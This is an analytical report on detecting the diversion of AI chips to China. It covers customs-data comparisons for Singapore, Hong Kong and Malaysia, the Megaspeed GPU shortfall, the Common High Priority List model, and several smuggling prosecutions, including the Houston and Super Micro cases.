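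An investigator cannot tell from price whether an item was legal to export. A six-digit code does not distinguish the restricted H100 from a weaker model made for the Chinese market. Countries can add more digits, but these differ between countries, so an investigator cannot compare them directly.

### Reading the figures for Asian hubs

Singapore is the best-known case in which billing locations are mistaken for delivery destinations. In the financial year that ended in January 2025, Nvidia attributed 18% of its revenue, about $23.7 billion, to customers with billing addresses there. According to Nvidia's annual report, shipments to Singapore accounted for less than 2% of revenue. Treating the billing figure as deliveries would therefore overstate the value of chips shipped to Singapore by more than $21 billion.

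The difference arises because large companies handle their invoices through a Singapore office. An American cloud company can pay for servers there and have them sent from Taiwan to Texas without the servers passing through Singapore customs. Nvidia reported that American customers accounted for over 99% of the data-centre computing revenue it billed to Singapore in the quarter ended July 2025. Billing figures may help an investigator find out who paid, but they are unsuitable for a mirror comparison.

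*Singapore's Investigations into Alice Huang (Huang Le) and Megaspeed International Pte Ltd* (2026), by Singapore's Ministry of Home Affairs, describes suspicious servers that companies physically exported through Singapore to Malaysia without the servers entering the Singapore market. The police wanted to know whether the servers had then gone somewhere other than the declared destination. The companies' declarations in Singapore could not settle this, so the police asked the United States and the destination countries for information, in effect attempting a mirror comparison for individual consignments.

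Trade between Hong Kong and mainland China needs different treatment because the mainland generally records imports by country of origin. An accelerator made in Taiwan counts as Taiwanese even if it arrives through Hong Kong, so comparing Hong Kong's re-exports with the mainland's imports "from Hong Kong" will show a huge discrepancy every year. The roughly 600,000 H200s waiting in Hong Kong in 2026 could produce another discrepancy even though their location is known, since Hong Kong would normally count them as imports before the mainland did.

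The size of the lawful trade can also hide diversion. Taiwan's exports to the United States rose by more than three quarters in 2025, to almost $200 billion, largely because of demand for AI servers. A 1% error in that figure would be almost $2 billion, enough to buy over 6,000 servers at $300,000 each. Companies are building data centres quickly in Malaysia and Thailand, so an investigator should expect steep growth in server imports there even without smuggling. It is more useful to compare a country's imports with the number of chips its data centres can hold and power. In one Malaysian case, it has been possible to attempt this for a single company.

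### Megaspeed's missing GPUs

Megaspeed is a cloud company registered in Singapore that rents out Nvidia's graphics processing units (GPUs), the type of chip that includes the H100. It split from the Chinese gaming company 7Road in 2023. According to Thairath Online's *Who is Megaspeed?* (2025), which summarises a Bloomberg investigation, the company held only $5.7 million in cash at the end of 2023. By November 2025 it had imported at least 136,000 GPUs worth $4.6 billion, and it had not explained who paid for them. Its customers included the Chinese technology company Alibaba, which US rules then allowed to rent such chips outside China.

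Bloomberg took the import figure from Malaysian and Indonesian customs records. It also obtained Nvidia's count of Megaspeed's equipment, which Nvidia had shared with US officials. Epoch AI quotes the result as servers and racks "equivalent to some 86,000 GPUs". The comparison is a stock reconciliation, the same check that a shop makes when it compares deliveries and sales with what is on the shelves:

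*U* = *I* + *P* − *E* − *C*

Here *U* is the number of GPUs unaccounted for, *I* is imports, *P* is purchases within the country, *E* is everything lawfully exported, returned, sold or scrapped, and *C* is the number counted. *I* is 136,000 and *C* is 86,000. Nothing is known about *P* and *E*, and leaving them out gives a *U* of 50,000. Epoch AI values these GPUs at about $1.7 billion and estimates that they have the computing capacity of about 111,000 H100s, because most seem to be from Nvidia's newer Blackwell generation.

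Several innocent explanations would reduce the figure. If Megaspeed moved servers from Malaysia to Indonesia, they would appear in both countries' import records, and a simple sum would count them twice. Nvidia's GB300 combines two GPUs with an ordinary processor, so 100 of them may be counted as 100 products or 200 GPUs. Timing could also explain part of the figure. *Megaspeed imported $787m of Nvidia chips after the 2025 ban* (Stanciuc, 2026), citing Bloomberg, reports that Malaysian records show Megaspeed imported at least 17,544 GB300 chips in November 2025. If the total of 136,000 includes these chips and Nvidia counted before they arrived, about 32,500 GPUs remain to be explained.

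Comparing only the totals may also hide a larger gap. More than half of the imported GPUs, or over 68,000, were Blackwells. Cryptopolitan's *Megaspeed’s Nvidia imports far exceed usage data, stoking China diversion concerns* (2025), a second-hand account of Bloomberg's report, adds that Nvidia's teams saw only a few thousand Blackwells in the data centres. If this refers to the same count, around 80,000 of the GPUs that Nvidia found were older models, but the customs records list fewer than 68,000 older GPUs. At least 12,000 older GPUs must then have come from another source, and more than 60,000 Blackwells were missing. An investigator should therefore reconcile each model separately, because a surplus of one can cancel out a shortage of another.

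### Nvidia's and Megaspeed's explanations

Nvidia said in mid-November 2025 that its visits had confirmed the GPUs were where they were supposed to be. In December it said it had also inspected separate warehouses holding the missing hardware and had identified "substantially" all the products. It would not say whether the number of GPUs in the warehouses matched the shortfall. Megaspeed denied any diversion.

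Storage is plausible up to a point. Megaspeed made most of its purchases in the six weeks before 15 May 2025, when the AI Diffusion Rule would have started requiring licences for Southeast Asia. A company hurrying to beat that deadline could have bought more servers than it had room for, but a smuggler who expected to be refused a licence could have done the same. Waiting was also expensive. If the hardware lost a fifth of its value each year, $1.7 billion worth would have lost about $170 million in six months, and most of the Blackwells had been in the region at least that long.

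Inspectors could test the explanation by counting the stored machines, comparing the models with the import records, and checking the electricity supply. At ten kilowatts per eight-GPU server, 50,000 H100s would draw over 60 megawatts at full power, and Blackwells would draw more. A data centre's operator would struggle to hide such a load from the electricity company, whereas machines in boxes would use almost no electricity.

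Later reporting made Nvidia's account less convincing. Stanciuc writes that two of the eight data-centre operators Nvidia said it had visited told Bloomberg they had no Megaspeed hardware. She also describes Nvidia's figure differently, as a count of the chips its hardware partners had sold to Megaspeed, and says it was 50,000 too low. If that is right, Nvidia may never have known about some of the sales, which is a different problem from failing to find the machines. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's biggest SEA customer exposes the limits of US AI export controls* points out that Nvidia sells most of its data-centre GPUs through intermediaries, which would fit this explanation.

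The imports of November 2025 also seem inconsistent with Nvidia's account. Nvidia says it banned all sales and shipments to Megaspeed that June and that the Commerce Department has since allowed it to send only parts and replacements. The 17,544 chips are hard to explain as spare parts, because they had a declared value of $787 million, or about $44,900 each, and made up roughly an eighth of everything Megaspeed had imported. A server builder might have sold them before the ban and delivered them later, or a reseller might have supplied them without telling Nvidia. The customs records show that the chips were delivered despite the ban, but establishing why would require the invoices.

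In November 2026 Megaspeed hired an American law firm to lead a "comprehensive census" of its GPUs, according to CNA's *Nvidia customer Megaspeed says it cooperated with US inspections* (2026). Evertiq's *US confirms criminal export control investigation into Megaspeed* (2026) reports that the company says it takes its export-control obligations "extremely seriously". A census could account for the missing chips if the law firm compared serial numbers with the sellers' records. A total alone would be much less useful, because equipment can change hands or move between sites before the count.

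### From the missing chips to criminal charges

US officials were suspicious of Megaspeed before Bloomberg published its comparison. The *Joint Statement from Department of Commerce and Department of Justice* (2026) dates the investigation to 2024 and attributes it to monitoring of possible chip diversion. It does not specify whether that monitoring involved customs data. In May 2025, investigators asked Nvidia for its records of direct and indirect sales to Megaspeed. In June, BIS agents and Singaporean officials carried out an end-use check, a visit to confirm that goods are at the location and with the party named in the paperwork.

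Singapore's police opened their own investigation in February 2025. They wanted information about the American server builder Supermicro, but the Ministry of Home Affairs says the company gave limited cooperation and repeated requests to the US authorities produced little. In February 2026 the police concluded that there was not enough evidence that Megaspeed's former chief executive had committed an offence over the possibly inaccurate declarations. They continued to investigate Megaspeed and six other people. Even with police powers, the government had the same problem as a private tracer, because the records it needed were in another country.

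The US Commerce Department put Megaspeed on its Entity List on 23 November 2026, together with six firms in Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand that it regarded as affiliates (Stanciuc, 2026, *US blacklists Megaspeed*). American companies now need a licence to sell to them, and the government usually refuses to grant one. The department can list a company without proving a crime in court.

Criminal charges followed on 8 December. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Three Defendants Charged In Superseding Indictment With Conspiring To Divert U.S. Technology* (2026) reports that prosecutors added a third defendant, Shuwei "Sam" Shao, to their March 2026 case against Yih-Shyan "Wally" Liaw and Ruei-Tsang "Steven" Chang over Supermicro servers. They allege that the three conspired with others to send servers containing Nvidia chips to China illegally, partly on behalf of Megaspeed and its customers.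 Epoch AI had treated the Supermicro and Megaspeed cases as separate when it added up smuggling allegations, so its total may count some chips twice.

The charges make diversion a more likely explanation for at least part of the shortfall, but they do not prove that the servers in the indictment are the ones missing from Nvidia's count. To prove that, prosecutors would need serial numbers, delivery records or messages about particular shipments. Investigators already had a company, a product, an approximate quantity and a period from the customs data, which was ample reason for an inspection. But the data could not identify any GPU that had crossed into China, or anyone who had knowingly sent one there.

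Finding all 136,000 GPUs in Malaysia and Indonesia would not necessarily clear Megaspeed, because the 2023 licence requirement for companies headquartered in China applies wherever the chips go. C4ADS found a complicated network of owners behind Megaspeed that may have ties to China, while Nvidia has said that the company is owned and run entirely outside the country. If Megaspeed's real headquarters were in China, the exporters could have broken the rules by shipping the chips to Malaysia, even if every customs declaration was accurate.

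## The Common High Priority List and a priority list for AI hardware

The Common High Priority List uses weapons investigators' findings to identify 50 classes of goods that Russia wants for its weapons. It lists each class by its six-digit HS customs code, so that exporters, banks and customs officers without weapons expertise know which shipments to check first. A list for AI hardware could work the same way, though customs codes are poorly suited to AI chips.

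### From wreckage to 50 codes

In May 2023 the US government warned exporters and banks about nine codes, all for electronics. In July it published a list of 38, compiled with the EU, the UK and Japan. BIS then added seven more, including codes for bearings. The list reached 50 in February 2024 with the addition of five codes for computer-controlled machine tools and their parts.

Under the European Commission's *List of Common High Priority Items* (2024), an item can qualify if investigators have found it in Russian military systems on the battlefield, or if it is critical to developing, producing or using those systems. The Commission's examples are the Kalibr and Kh-101 cruise missiles, the Orlan-10 drone and the Ka-52 helicopter. Machine tools can qualify only under the second criterion, because they shape a missile's metal parts but don't end up in the wreckage. The Commission gives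 no minimum number of finds, so outsiders cannot check why some items made the list and others didn't.

The tiers in BIS's *Common High Priority Items List (CHPL)* (2024) depend partly on how hard it is for Russia to get the goods elsewhere.

| Tier | Codes | Goods | Reason for the ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | Integrated circuits | Critical to precision-guided weapons; no Russian production and few makers worldwide |
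| 2 | 5 | Network equipment, radio navigation, some capacitors | Russia may make some but prefers those from the US and its partners |
| 3.A | 16 | Transistors, connectors, cameras, computer processing units | Found in weapons, but more suppliers exist |
| 3.B | 9 | Bearings, optical devices, aircraft parts | Mechanical and other parts used in weapons |
| 4.A | 11 | Equipment for making and testing electronics | Needed for production |
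| 4.B | 5 | Computer-controlled machine tools and their parts | Needed for production; Russia relies heavily on Western technology |

The governments describe the list as open to revision, but *Russian CHP Imports Tracker* (Risinger and Hilgenstock, 2026) still counted 50 codes in July 2026. When investigators found petrol generating sets and switches in Iranian and Chinese drones that Russia was using, the EU put their two codes in a separate annex in February 2025. The European Commission's *Enhanced Due Diligence for Operators Manufacturing and/or Trading with CHP Items* (2025) asks exporters to treat these two codes exactly like the 50.

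### Duties and recommendations

Sanctions law already prohibits exporting these goods, along with many others, to Russia. The list shows companies and officials where to concentrate their checks, and adds no ban of its own. The EU requires exporters of listed goods to forbid their customers by contract from re-exporting them to Russia, to assess the risk that customers will do so anyway, and to take steps to reduce that risk. Warning signs include a customer founded after the sanctions began and a surge in orders from a country with no known market for the product. Companies that sell only within the EU or to partner countries are exempt from the risk assessment.

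These duties make tracing more consequential, because if a listed item turns up in Russia, national authorities may treat the EU exporter's failure to make adequate checks as a violation of sanctions law. A 2025 decision of the Council of the EU also lets national authorities require a permit to export a wider group of technology goods to any third country, once they have told the exporter that the goods may be bound for Russia.

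American practice relies more on recommendations. JD Supra reports that, for the nine codes in Tiers 1 and 2, BIS has published best practices and a sample certificate that exporters can ask customers to sign. BIS's *Bureau of Industry and Security Issues New Guidance to Financial Institutions* (2024) recommends that banks use public trade data to check whether their customers have shipped listed goods to Russia since 2023. BIS doesn't expect banks to investigate every payment before making it, but a bank that knowingly finances a shipment that breaks the rules is liable, under the same broad definition of knowledge that applies to sellers.

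Customs offices in countries outside the coalition may use the list but don't have to. The UK government's *Common High Priority Items list* (2023) is available in Armenian, Georgian, Kazakh, Uzbek, Mandarin, Russian and Turkish, which suggests which countries' traders and officials the British most wanted to reach.

### How well the list covers real weapons

CAR and Hayes compared the list with components from Kh-69 cruise missiles, North Korean missiles and Shahed-pattern drones. About 40% of the Kh-69 parts and more than 25% of the drone parts were in Tier 1, and less than 10% of the whole sample was not on the list. The analysts put parts they could not identify in a separate category.

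Governments chose the codes after seeing similar wreckage, so the result is less impressive than it looks. The North Korean missiles are the fairest test, since the Commission's examples are all Russian weapons. The codes are also so broad that Tier 1 covers every chip, with one code each for processors, memories and amplifiers and a fourth for all other integrated circuits. The 40% is therefore little more than the proportion of chips among the Kh-69's components.

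High coverage also means catching a great deal of ordinary trade. *Russian CHP Imports Tracker* (Risinger, Talalaievskyi and Hilgenstock, 2026) found that even before the war Russia took an almost negligible share of the coalition's exports under these codes. China takes so much that re-exports to Russia would not be noticeable in the totals. Defenders of the list can reply that a broad code is little burden if it only prompts a check, and that the EU exempts trade among partners. This is convincing for a large exporter with a compliance department, but less so for a customs officer who has to choose ten crates out of a thousand to inspect.

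### Trade and prices since 2022

Risinger and Hilgenstock report that Russia's imports of listed goods have fallen by more than half in value, and that China's share has risen from 25–30% before the war to about 75%. Direct exports from the coalition have almost stopped. But the steepest fall came in the spring of 2022, over a year before the list was published, so it must be due to the export controls themselves and to companies leaving the Russian market.

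*Working Around Sanctions* (Emlinger and Lefebvre, 2025) reaches a different conclusion about the total. It finds that for 73% of the listed codes, countries outside the coalition had fully replaced the lost supplies by 2023, and Russia was spending more on these goods than before. Differences in the data probably explain much of the disagreement. Risinger and colleagues rely on what Russia's trading partners declare, and acknowledge that this almost certainly undercounts the trade. The Kyiv School of Economics' earlier study used Russian customs records for a similar group of codes and found a fall of only about 10% in 2023. The true reduction by that year was therefore probably well under half.

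The evidence on prices is more consistent. Emlinger and Lefebvre estimate that import prices for listed goods rose by 122%. According to The Moscow Times (2025), *From sanctions to price surges* (Korhonen and Simola, 2025), a Bank of Finland study of exports to Russia, found that prices of controlled Chinese goods sent to Russia rose by 87% between 2021 and 2024, against 9% for similar goods sent elsewhere. Fortune (2025) instead describes the 9% as the rise for sanctioned goods from other countries. Its ball-bearing example doesn't depend on that comparison. China's ball-bearing exports to Russia rose by 76% in value and fell by 13% in quantity, so the average price roughly doubled (1.76 / 0.87 ≈ 2.0).

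Risinger and Hilgenstock estimate that Russia paid China a premium of about 300% in 2025 over what China's other customers paid. Russia's premium over world prices, across all its listed imports, was below 50% for most of the war. These figures can both be true. If China normally sells a bearing for $2 and the world price is $6, a Russian buyer who pays $8 pays 300% more than China's other customers but only 33% more than the world price. The premiums are based on average prices within a code, so some of the increase could come from Russia buying better or larger models. Russia also paid China a premium in 2021, and Risinger and Hilgenstock do not say what caused the later rise.

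### Switching suppliers

Critics of the controls can point out that Russia changed suppliers easily. Hong Kong largely took over the trade in processors and the "other" category of chips, and may well be reselling Western products. Malaysia, Kazakhstan and Thailand supplied more bearings and optical parts. A trader can also declare a listed part under an unlisted code. Enforcement within the coalition also has gaps. The European Court of Auditors warns in *EU trade sanctions against the Russian Federation* (2026) that differences between national authorities let companies choose the most lenient one.

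Emlinger and Lefebvre reply that a coalition of only some countries cannot expect to cut off supplies completely, but that Russia has to pay higher prices. The added expense may be modest for weapons. If a missile contains 300 foreign parts at an average of $10, quadrupling their price adds $9,000 to a weapon that may cost hundreds of thousands. A similar premium on AI chips would hurt buyers far more, because chips are a large part of the cost of a data centre. Doubling the price of 10,000 accelerators that normally sell for $30,000 each would add $300 million.

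Pressure on banks can also reduce exports from countries that do not apply the list. India's exports of Tier 3.A goods to Russia were between $1 million and $10 million a month in 2023. In July 2024 a senior US Treasury official reportedly sent Indian banks a letter warning them about financing such trade. Exports reached $137 million in August and fell to $7 million in September. Risinger and colleagues credit the threat of sanctions for much of this drop, although exports were still rising in the month after the letter.

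### Which AI hardware to list

The Common High Priority List already includes codes for most AI hardware. BIS names 3A090, its control number for advanced AI chips, among the items the 50 codes cover. But none of the codes covers only AI hardware, which is as much a problem here as in trade statistics. The memory code covers all kinds of memory chips, and the networking code includes home and office routers.

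| Hardware | HS code | Tier on the Russian list | Evidence of diversion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accelerators without a board | 8542.31 | 1 | Weak; most published cases concern boards or servers |
| Multi-chip boards | 8471.80 or 8473.30 | 4.A for the first; second not listed | Moderate; shipment records and purchase contracts name the chips but not always their form |
| Complete servers | 8471.50 | 3.A | Strong; criminal charges and the Megaspeed shortfall |
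| High-bandwidth memory | 8542.32 | 1 | None in the cases described so far |
| Fast networking gear | 8517.62 | 2 | Weak; one university contract |

High-bandwidth memory (HBM) consists of stacked memory chips that feed data to an accelerator. Most of it crosses borders inside finished accelerators, so a separate entry would matter mainly for memory shipped to a chipmaker. Governments could list HBM without evidence of diversion, on the same grounds as machine tools. It also resembles the goods in Tier 1 because three companies, SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron, make most of the world's supply.

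The evidence for listing networking gear comes from C4ADS's *Chinese Procurement of Restricted AI Chips*, which describes a contract that Peking University's Health Science Centre awarded for a medical AI platform. The order included an Nvidia Quantum-2 switch, which links servers at high speed, as well as Dell storage and a Huawei server. One switch is weak evidence, but large clusters cannot work without such equipment, so networking gear belongs on an AI hardware list at a lower priority until investigators find more.

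Because the codes are so broad, the list should name product models, such as the H100 or the Quantum-2 QM9700, and give the codes each might be shipped under. Suppose a country imports 10,000 ordinary servers and 500 AI servers under 8471.50, and 25 of the AI servers are going to unauthorised buyers. An inspector who picks servers by code alone will find, on average, one diverted machine in every 420 inspected, compared with one in every 20 if the inspector can pick out the listed models.

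Smugglers will leave the model off the customs form, so officers need another way to spot AI servers, such as value by weight. A $300,000 AI server that weighs 130 kilograms is worth about $2,300 per kilogram, while an $8,000 server that weighs 25 kilograms is worth $320 per kilogram. A smuggler could declare a lower value, but would then have to explain to the bank why the payment was much larger. Governments could also add digits to their national customs codes to distinguish AI servers. A new six-digit international code would take longer, because countries revise those codes together only every few years, and the next edition takes effect in 2028.

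### A list beside the technical thresholds

US rules already define the chips that need a licence by their performance. The 2023 rule set the main limit at a total processing performance (TPP) of 4,800. It set a lower limit of 1,600 for chips with a *performance density* of at least 5.92, where

performance density = TPP / chip area in square millimetres.

The second test stops a manufacturer from avoiding the first by dividing a large processor into several small ones. An H100 has a TPP of about 15,800 and an area of 814 square millimetres, so its density is about 19.4 and it exceeds both limits. The weaker H20 has the same area but a TPP of about 2,370 and a density of 2.9. It falls below both limits, so the government had to restrict it separately in 2025. Neither measure applies to network switches. HBM has had its own threshold, based on bandwidth per square millimetre, since a December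 2024 rule.

A threshold covers a new chip on the day its maker releases it, without anyone having to add it to a list. But nobody can tell a chip's TPP from its packaging. BIS could combine the two approaches by publishing the model names of all products above the thresholds and using evidence of diversion only to decide which to check first. The list would also have to show which models, such as the H200, can be exported lawfully under licence.

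The ranking should depend on computing capacity as well as the number of finds, because ranking models by the number of contracts alone could direct inspectors to a few old accelerators that add little capacity. C4ADS found that a Chinese state research institute had bought four A100s from a supplier that was not an authorised Nvidia distributor. By TPP, an A100 equals about a third of an H100. Even if all 56 chips in C4ADS's contracts were A100s, they would equal about 18 H100s, compared with the estimated 111,000 H100-equivalents missing from Nvidia's count of Megaspeed's equipment.

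### Keeping an AI list current

In Ukraine, every new strike leaves parts to examine. Without such wreckage, the compilers of an AI list would have to combine purchase contracts, shipment records, court files, end-use checks and whatever hardware investigators manage to inspect. Each source misses different things. Contracts come mostly from public institutions, which have to publish them, and reveal little about private companies. Shipment records are more likely to expose careless smugglers. Court files are detailed but appear late. US officials began investigating Megaspeed in 2024, and the charges that mention it came in December 2026, after Nvidia had introduced a new generation of chips.

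A contract may not be evidence of diversion. The United States has restricted the A100 since October 2022, but a Chinese dealer could still be selling units that arrived before then. In another of C4ADS's examples, Shanghai Maritime University sought two A800s and ten RTX 4090 gaming cards but had not yet awarded the tender, so the tender is evidence only of demand. Compilers should therefore record the kind and date of the evidence for each model, and look for a serial number or shipping record that shows the chip was exported after the control took effect.

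The AI list would also need revising on a fixed timetable, perhaps every six months, because a list of models goes out of date faster than a list of broad codes. A bearing made in 2026 has the same HS code as one made in 2022, but an AI list from 2022 would contain neither the H200 nor the B200. The compilers could publish the models for sellers and banks to use, but keep the value-by-weight limits confidential so that smugglers don't know how low a value they can declare.

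## What AI chip smuggling prosecutions show about diversion and its detection

Since the start of 2025, prosecutors in the United States, Singapore and Taiwan have charged more than two dozen people with diverting AI chips and servers or with lying to suppliers about who would use them. Prosecutors can use bank records, private messages and testimony to describe parts of a scheme that don't appear in trade statistics, such as who paid and what the buyer told the seller. Their accounts also give some idea of how investigators first learned of each scheme. According to the published accounts, none of these cases began with an AI chip found in China, whereas weapons tracers start with a component from a seized weapon and work back through its supply chain.

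### The main cases

Most of the claims in these cases are still allegations. A guilty plea settles the case against the person who enters it, but other defendants can still contest the same facts. The table's Tampa and Los Angeles routes come from *Prosecutors Map Nvidia's Smuggling Route to China* (Dennis, 2026), the Taiwanese case from EconoTimes, and the Singaporean quantities from Epoch AI.

| Case and defendants | Hardware and value | Route | How it came to light | Status |
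|---|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore: Aaron Woon, Alan Wei, Li Ming | Servers with about 15,600 H100s, $390 million | Singapore to Malaysia; final destination unclear | Anonymous tip | Charged with fraud, February 2025 |
| ALX Solutions, California: Chuan Geng, Shiwei Yang | H100s and other chips, tens of millions of dollars | California to China, partly through Singapore and Malaysia | Not stated; shipments and payments are the main evidence | Charged, August 2025 |
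| Hao Global, Houston ("Operation Gatekeeper"): Alan Hsu, Fanyue Gong, Benlin Yuan | H100s and H200s, $160 million | North Carolina and New York to China through third countries | Tip about a warehouse | Hsu and company pleaded guilty, October 2025; Gong and Yuan deny the charges |
| Janford Realtor, Tampa: Hon Ning Ho, Cham Li and two others | 400 A100s exported, 50 H200s stopped; $3.89 million in payments | Florida to China through Malaysia and Thailand | Not stated | Indicted, November 2025 |
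| Super Micro, New York: Wally Liaw, Steven Chang, Willy Sun, Sam Shao | Servers with H100s, H200s and B200s, $2.5 billion | United States to Taiwan, Southeast Asia and China | Not stated; company audits raised early suspicions | Sun pleaded guilty, October 2026; Liaw denies the charges; Chang at large; Shao charged, December 2026 |
| Keelung, Taiwan: nine people | 130 servers with B300s, 74 of them allegedly sent to China | Not stated | Not stated | Indicted, August 2026 |
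| Earthmade Computer, Los Angeles: Greg Lui | Servers, more than $300 million | Los Angeles to China through Kuala Lumpur | Not stated | Indicted and arrested, October 2026 |

The dollar values in these cases measure different things. The $160 million in the Houston case includes chips that Hsu only tried to export. The $3.89 million in the Tampa case is what the group received by wire transfer. The $2.5 billion in the Super Micro case is the value of everything sold to one middleman.

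Most of the cases trace the chips only as far as companies, but in the Justice Department's *California Man Arrested for Smuggling More Than $300 Million in Export-Controlled Computer* (2026), an FBI official alleges that Lui sold the technology to the Chinese government. If prosecutors can prove that, the case will bear more directly on China's own responsibility than a sale to a trader in Shenzhen would.

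EconoTimes counted 14 defendants in five American cases. It reported guilty pleas, judgments and one decision excluding key evidence, but does not name the case in which that decision was made. The decision is separate from a dispute in the Houston case over White House records, which concerned what prosecutors had to hand over to the defence.

### The Houston purchases

Hao Global belonged to Alan Hao Hsu, a businessman from Missouri City, near Houston. The local US attorney called the business a shell company with virtually no assets. Yet Hsu agreed to buy more than 7,000 H100s and H200s from the computer maker Lenovo for about $160 million, according to The Wire China, which reconstructed the scheme from court documents.

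Hao Global's first order was for 60 baseboards, circuit boards that each connect up to eight GPUs. It paid $10.8 million for them in October 2024, or $22,500 per GPU if every board was full. Hsu told Lenovo's compliance staff that the user was in the United States, but the real buyer was a company in Shenzhen. In November a logistics firm collected the boards from Lenovo's distribution centre in North Carolina, took them to New York, and flew them to Singapore and on to Hong Kong.

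For the second order, investigators could match a payment from the customer to a payment to the seller:

1. On 15 January 2025 Fortune Global, a logistics company in Hong Kong, wired Hao Global $1.5 million.
2. Two days later Hsu paid Lenovo the same amount as a deposit on 300 baseboards, which carried 800 H100s and 1,600 H200s and cost $55.6 million.
3. Hsu told Lenovo that the end user was an AI company in Thailand.
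4. In February Hsu tried to export the first boards through Atlanta, where BIS agents detained them.

Two equal payments two days apart are good evidence that Fortune Global was funding the purchase. It is less certain who controlled Fortune Global. On paper it has a single owner, but The Wire China found that somebody had set up its website with an email address from Shengda, a logistics company in Shenzhen. One of its suppliers had also called Fortune Global a Shengda subsidiary in a regulatory filing. Altogether, Hsu and Hao Global received more than $50 million in transfers that originated in China, according to the Justice Department's *U.S. Authorities Shut Down Major China-Linked AI Tech Smuggling Network*.

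Lenovo said it had made a standard domestic sale to a customer who falsified his identity and paperwork. A sale within the United States needs no export licence, so Lenovo had less reason to examine it than a sale abroad. But a company without assets was ordering $55.6 million of hardware on a 2.7% deposit, and for the second order it named a user in Thailand. Erich Grunewald, who studies chip smuggling, told The Wire China that the question for Lenovo was whether it should have done better due diligence. The court documents do not indicate that Lenovo took part in the scheme.

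### The SANDKYAN warehouse

After the detention in Atlanta, Hsu turned to warehouses around New York. In *Criminal Complaint* (2025), the sworn statement supporting the charge against Yuan, BIS agent Tyler Fox describes these warehouses and reports that a batch of Hsu's GPUs reached one of them on 15 March 2025. The American logistics company that ran it was working for a Chinese logistics company. Its orders typically gave only the number of pallets and their weight and dimensions, so its records would have been of little use for tracing a particular board.

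Prosecutors say that Fanyue "Tom" Gong, a former IBM engineer who ran a small IT business in New York, directed the relabelling through a group chat with 20 to 30 members. Workers covered Nvidia's labels and barcodes with stickers for an invented brand, SANDKYAN. The export declarations described the goods as "adapters", "adapter modules" or "contactor controllers". The Wire China counts five relabelled shipments, which went to Canada and probably on to China.

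On 10 May 2025 agents received information about pallets of Nvidia GPUs in a New Jersey warehouse. They visited two days later, one of them undercover, and saw people applying the false labels. BIS then moved the GPUs to a government-controlled building without telling the smugglers, who concluded that the undercover agent had stolen them. On 20 May someone connected with Fortune Global offered the agent $1 million to return the GPUs, provided a team could inspect them first.

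Benlin Yuan, who ran the American subsidiary of a Beijing data-centre company, allegedly helped organise the inspectors. On 27 May investigators watched on surveillance cameras as the inspectors opened the SANDKYAN boxes and compared the contents with photographs showing Nvidia labels. The smugglers had hidden the boards' identity from customs officers, but they needed their own record of it to know what they were paying for. An associate then wired the money to a government-controlled account. When three lorries came for the goods the next day, BIS detained the shipment.

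A cooperating witness told agents that Yuan had objected to putting fake labels on another batch because they would look suspicious. The witness removed Nvidia's labels but did not replace them.

Not all of the relabelled GPUs came from Hsu. In two instances, the pallets bound for the New Jersey warehouse came from a vendor in Massachusetts. Fox connects Hsu's purchases to the pallets found at the warehouse through a shared Hong Kong customer and a shared American logistics company. This links the businesses, but only serial numbers could link individual boards to Hsu's purchases. Far fewer GPUs reached China than the headline value suggests. Epoch AI, citing Hsu's plea agreement, puts the number at 1,776 H100s, about a quarter of what Hsu had agreed to buy.

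### A change of policy before the trial

The Justice Department announced the Houston case on 8 December 2025, the day President Trump said approved Chinese customers could buy the H200. Hsu's exports took place between October 2024 and May 2025, when the H200 still required a licence that the government was expected to refuse. Trump's statement nevertheless gave Gong and Yuan's defence an argument. The judge ordered the government to produce records of Trump's deliberations with China, which one of the two defendants wanted. Bloomberg Tax's *Trump’s China-Nvidia Dealing Threatens DOJ Chip Smuggling Trial* reports that the judge had indicated that refusing to produce them would warrant dismissing the case.

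Judge Kenneth Hoyt withdrew the order in June 2026 and postponed the trial, according to Bloomberg Law's *Judge in Nvidia Suit Withdraws Demand for White House Records* (2026). The episode shows a weakness in using prosecutions to establish facts about diversion. A court may have good evidence about where the chips went but never rule on it, for reasons unrelated to the hardware.

### Super Micro and its Southeast Asian customer

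The Super Micro case is more than ten times larger by value and involves people inside the company that built the servers. Liaw co-founded Super Micro and sat on its board, Chang was a general manager in its Taiwan office, and Sun worked as a contractor and broker. The March 2026 indictment identifies their Southeast Asian customer only as "Company-1".

Nonpro Archive's *How prosecutors allege Supermicro-linked employees and associates diverted AI servers to China* reports allegations that Super Micro often assembled the servers in the United States, shipped them to its own facilities in Taiwan and delivered them to Company-1, and that brokers then had them repacked in unmarked boxes and sent to China. Company-1 bought servers for about $2.5 billion from 2024 onwards. Prosecutors allege that most of what it ordered ended up in China, but they give a dollar figure for diversion only for late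 April to mid-May 2025, when servers worth more than $510 million allegedly went there. That burst of sales ended at about the time the AI Diffusion Rule was due to take effect, so the smugglers may have been hurrying to beat the same deadline as Megaspeed.

Super Micro's compliance staff noticed the growth in Company-1's orders, placed holds on shipments and started audits. Prosecutors allege that Liaw and Chang got the holds lifted, and that Chang arranged for a "friendly" auditor and helped produce false leases to make it look as if Company-1 had enough data-centre space for all its servers.

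The defendants still needed machines to show the auditors, so they allegedly filled Company-1's warehouses with non-working dummy servers. EconoTimes reports that the compliance team recorded 2,107 servers in August 2025, after the real ones had gone to China. Epoch AI estimates that the whole $2.5 billion bought about 80,000 chips, which works out to $250,000 per eight-chip server. At that price, the $510 million of servers shipped in the spring would be about 2,040 machines. That is close to the August count, so the dummies may have stood in for roughly those shipments, though the match could be a coincidence.

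### The inspection of December 2025 and Sun's plea

In December 2025 the Commerce Department planned its own end-use check at Company-1. A recording from 18 December, the day before the check, allegedly shows Sun and others loosening labels and serial-number stickers with a hair dryer and attaching them to dummy servers. Prosecutors say that the group then packed the dummies in Super Micro boxes, and that Sun answered officials' questions while pretending to be an assistant at the buyer's law firm.

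An inspector who relied on the labels could have found every serial number on the list without seeing a working machine. Prosecutors had the recording by the time a grand jury indicted the three men on 17 March 2026. Nonpro Archive's summary does not explain who made the recording or how prosecutors obtained it.

*Super Micro case 'fixer' pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Sun pleaded guilty on 8 October 2026 in a deal with prosecutors. EconoTimes dates the plea agreement to 12 November, but AsiaOne's *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers* (2026) describes a court filing of 9 October that already recorded the plea. The four counts include conspiracies to violate export controls, to smuggle goods and to defraud the United States. Sun must provide information and testify if prosecutors ask, and the court will sentence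 him in September 2027.

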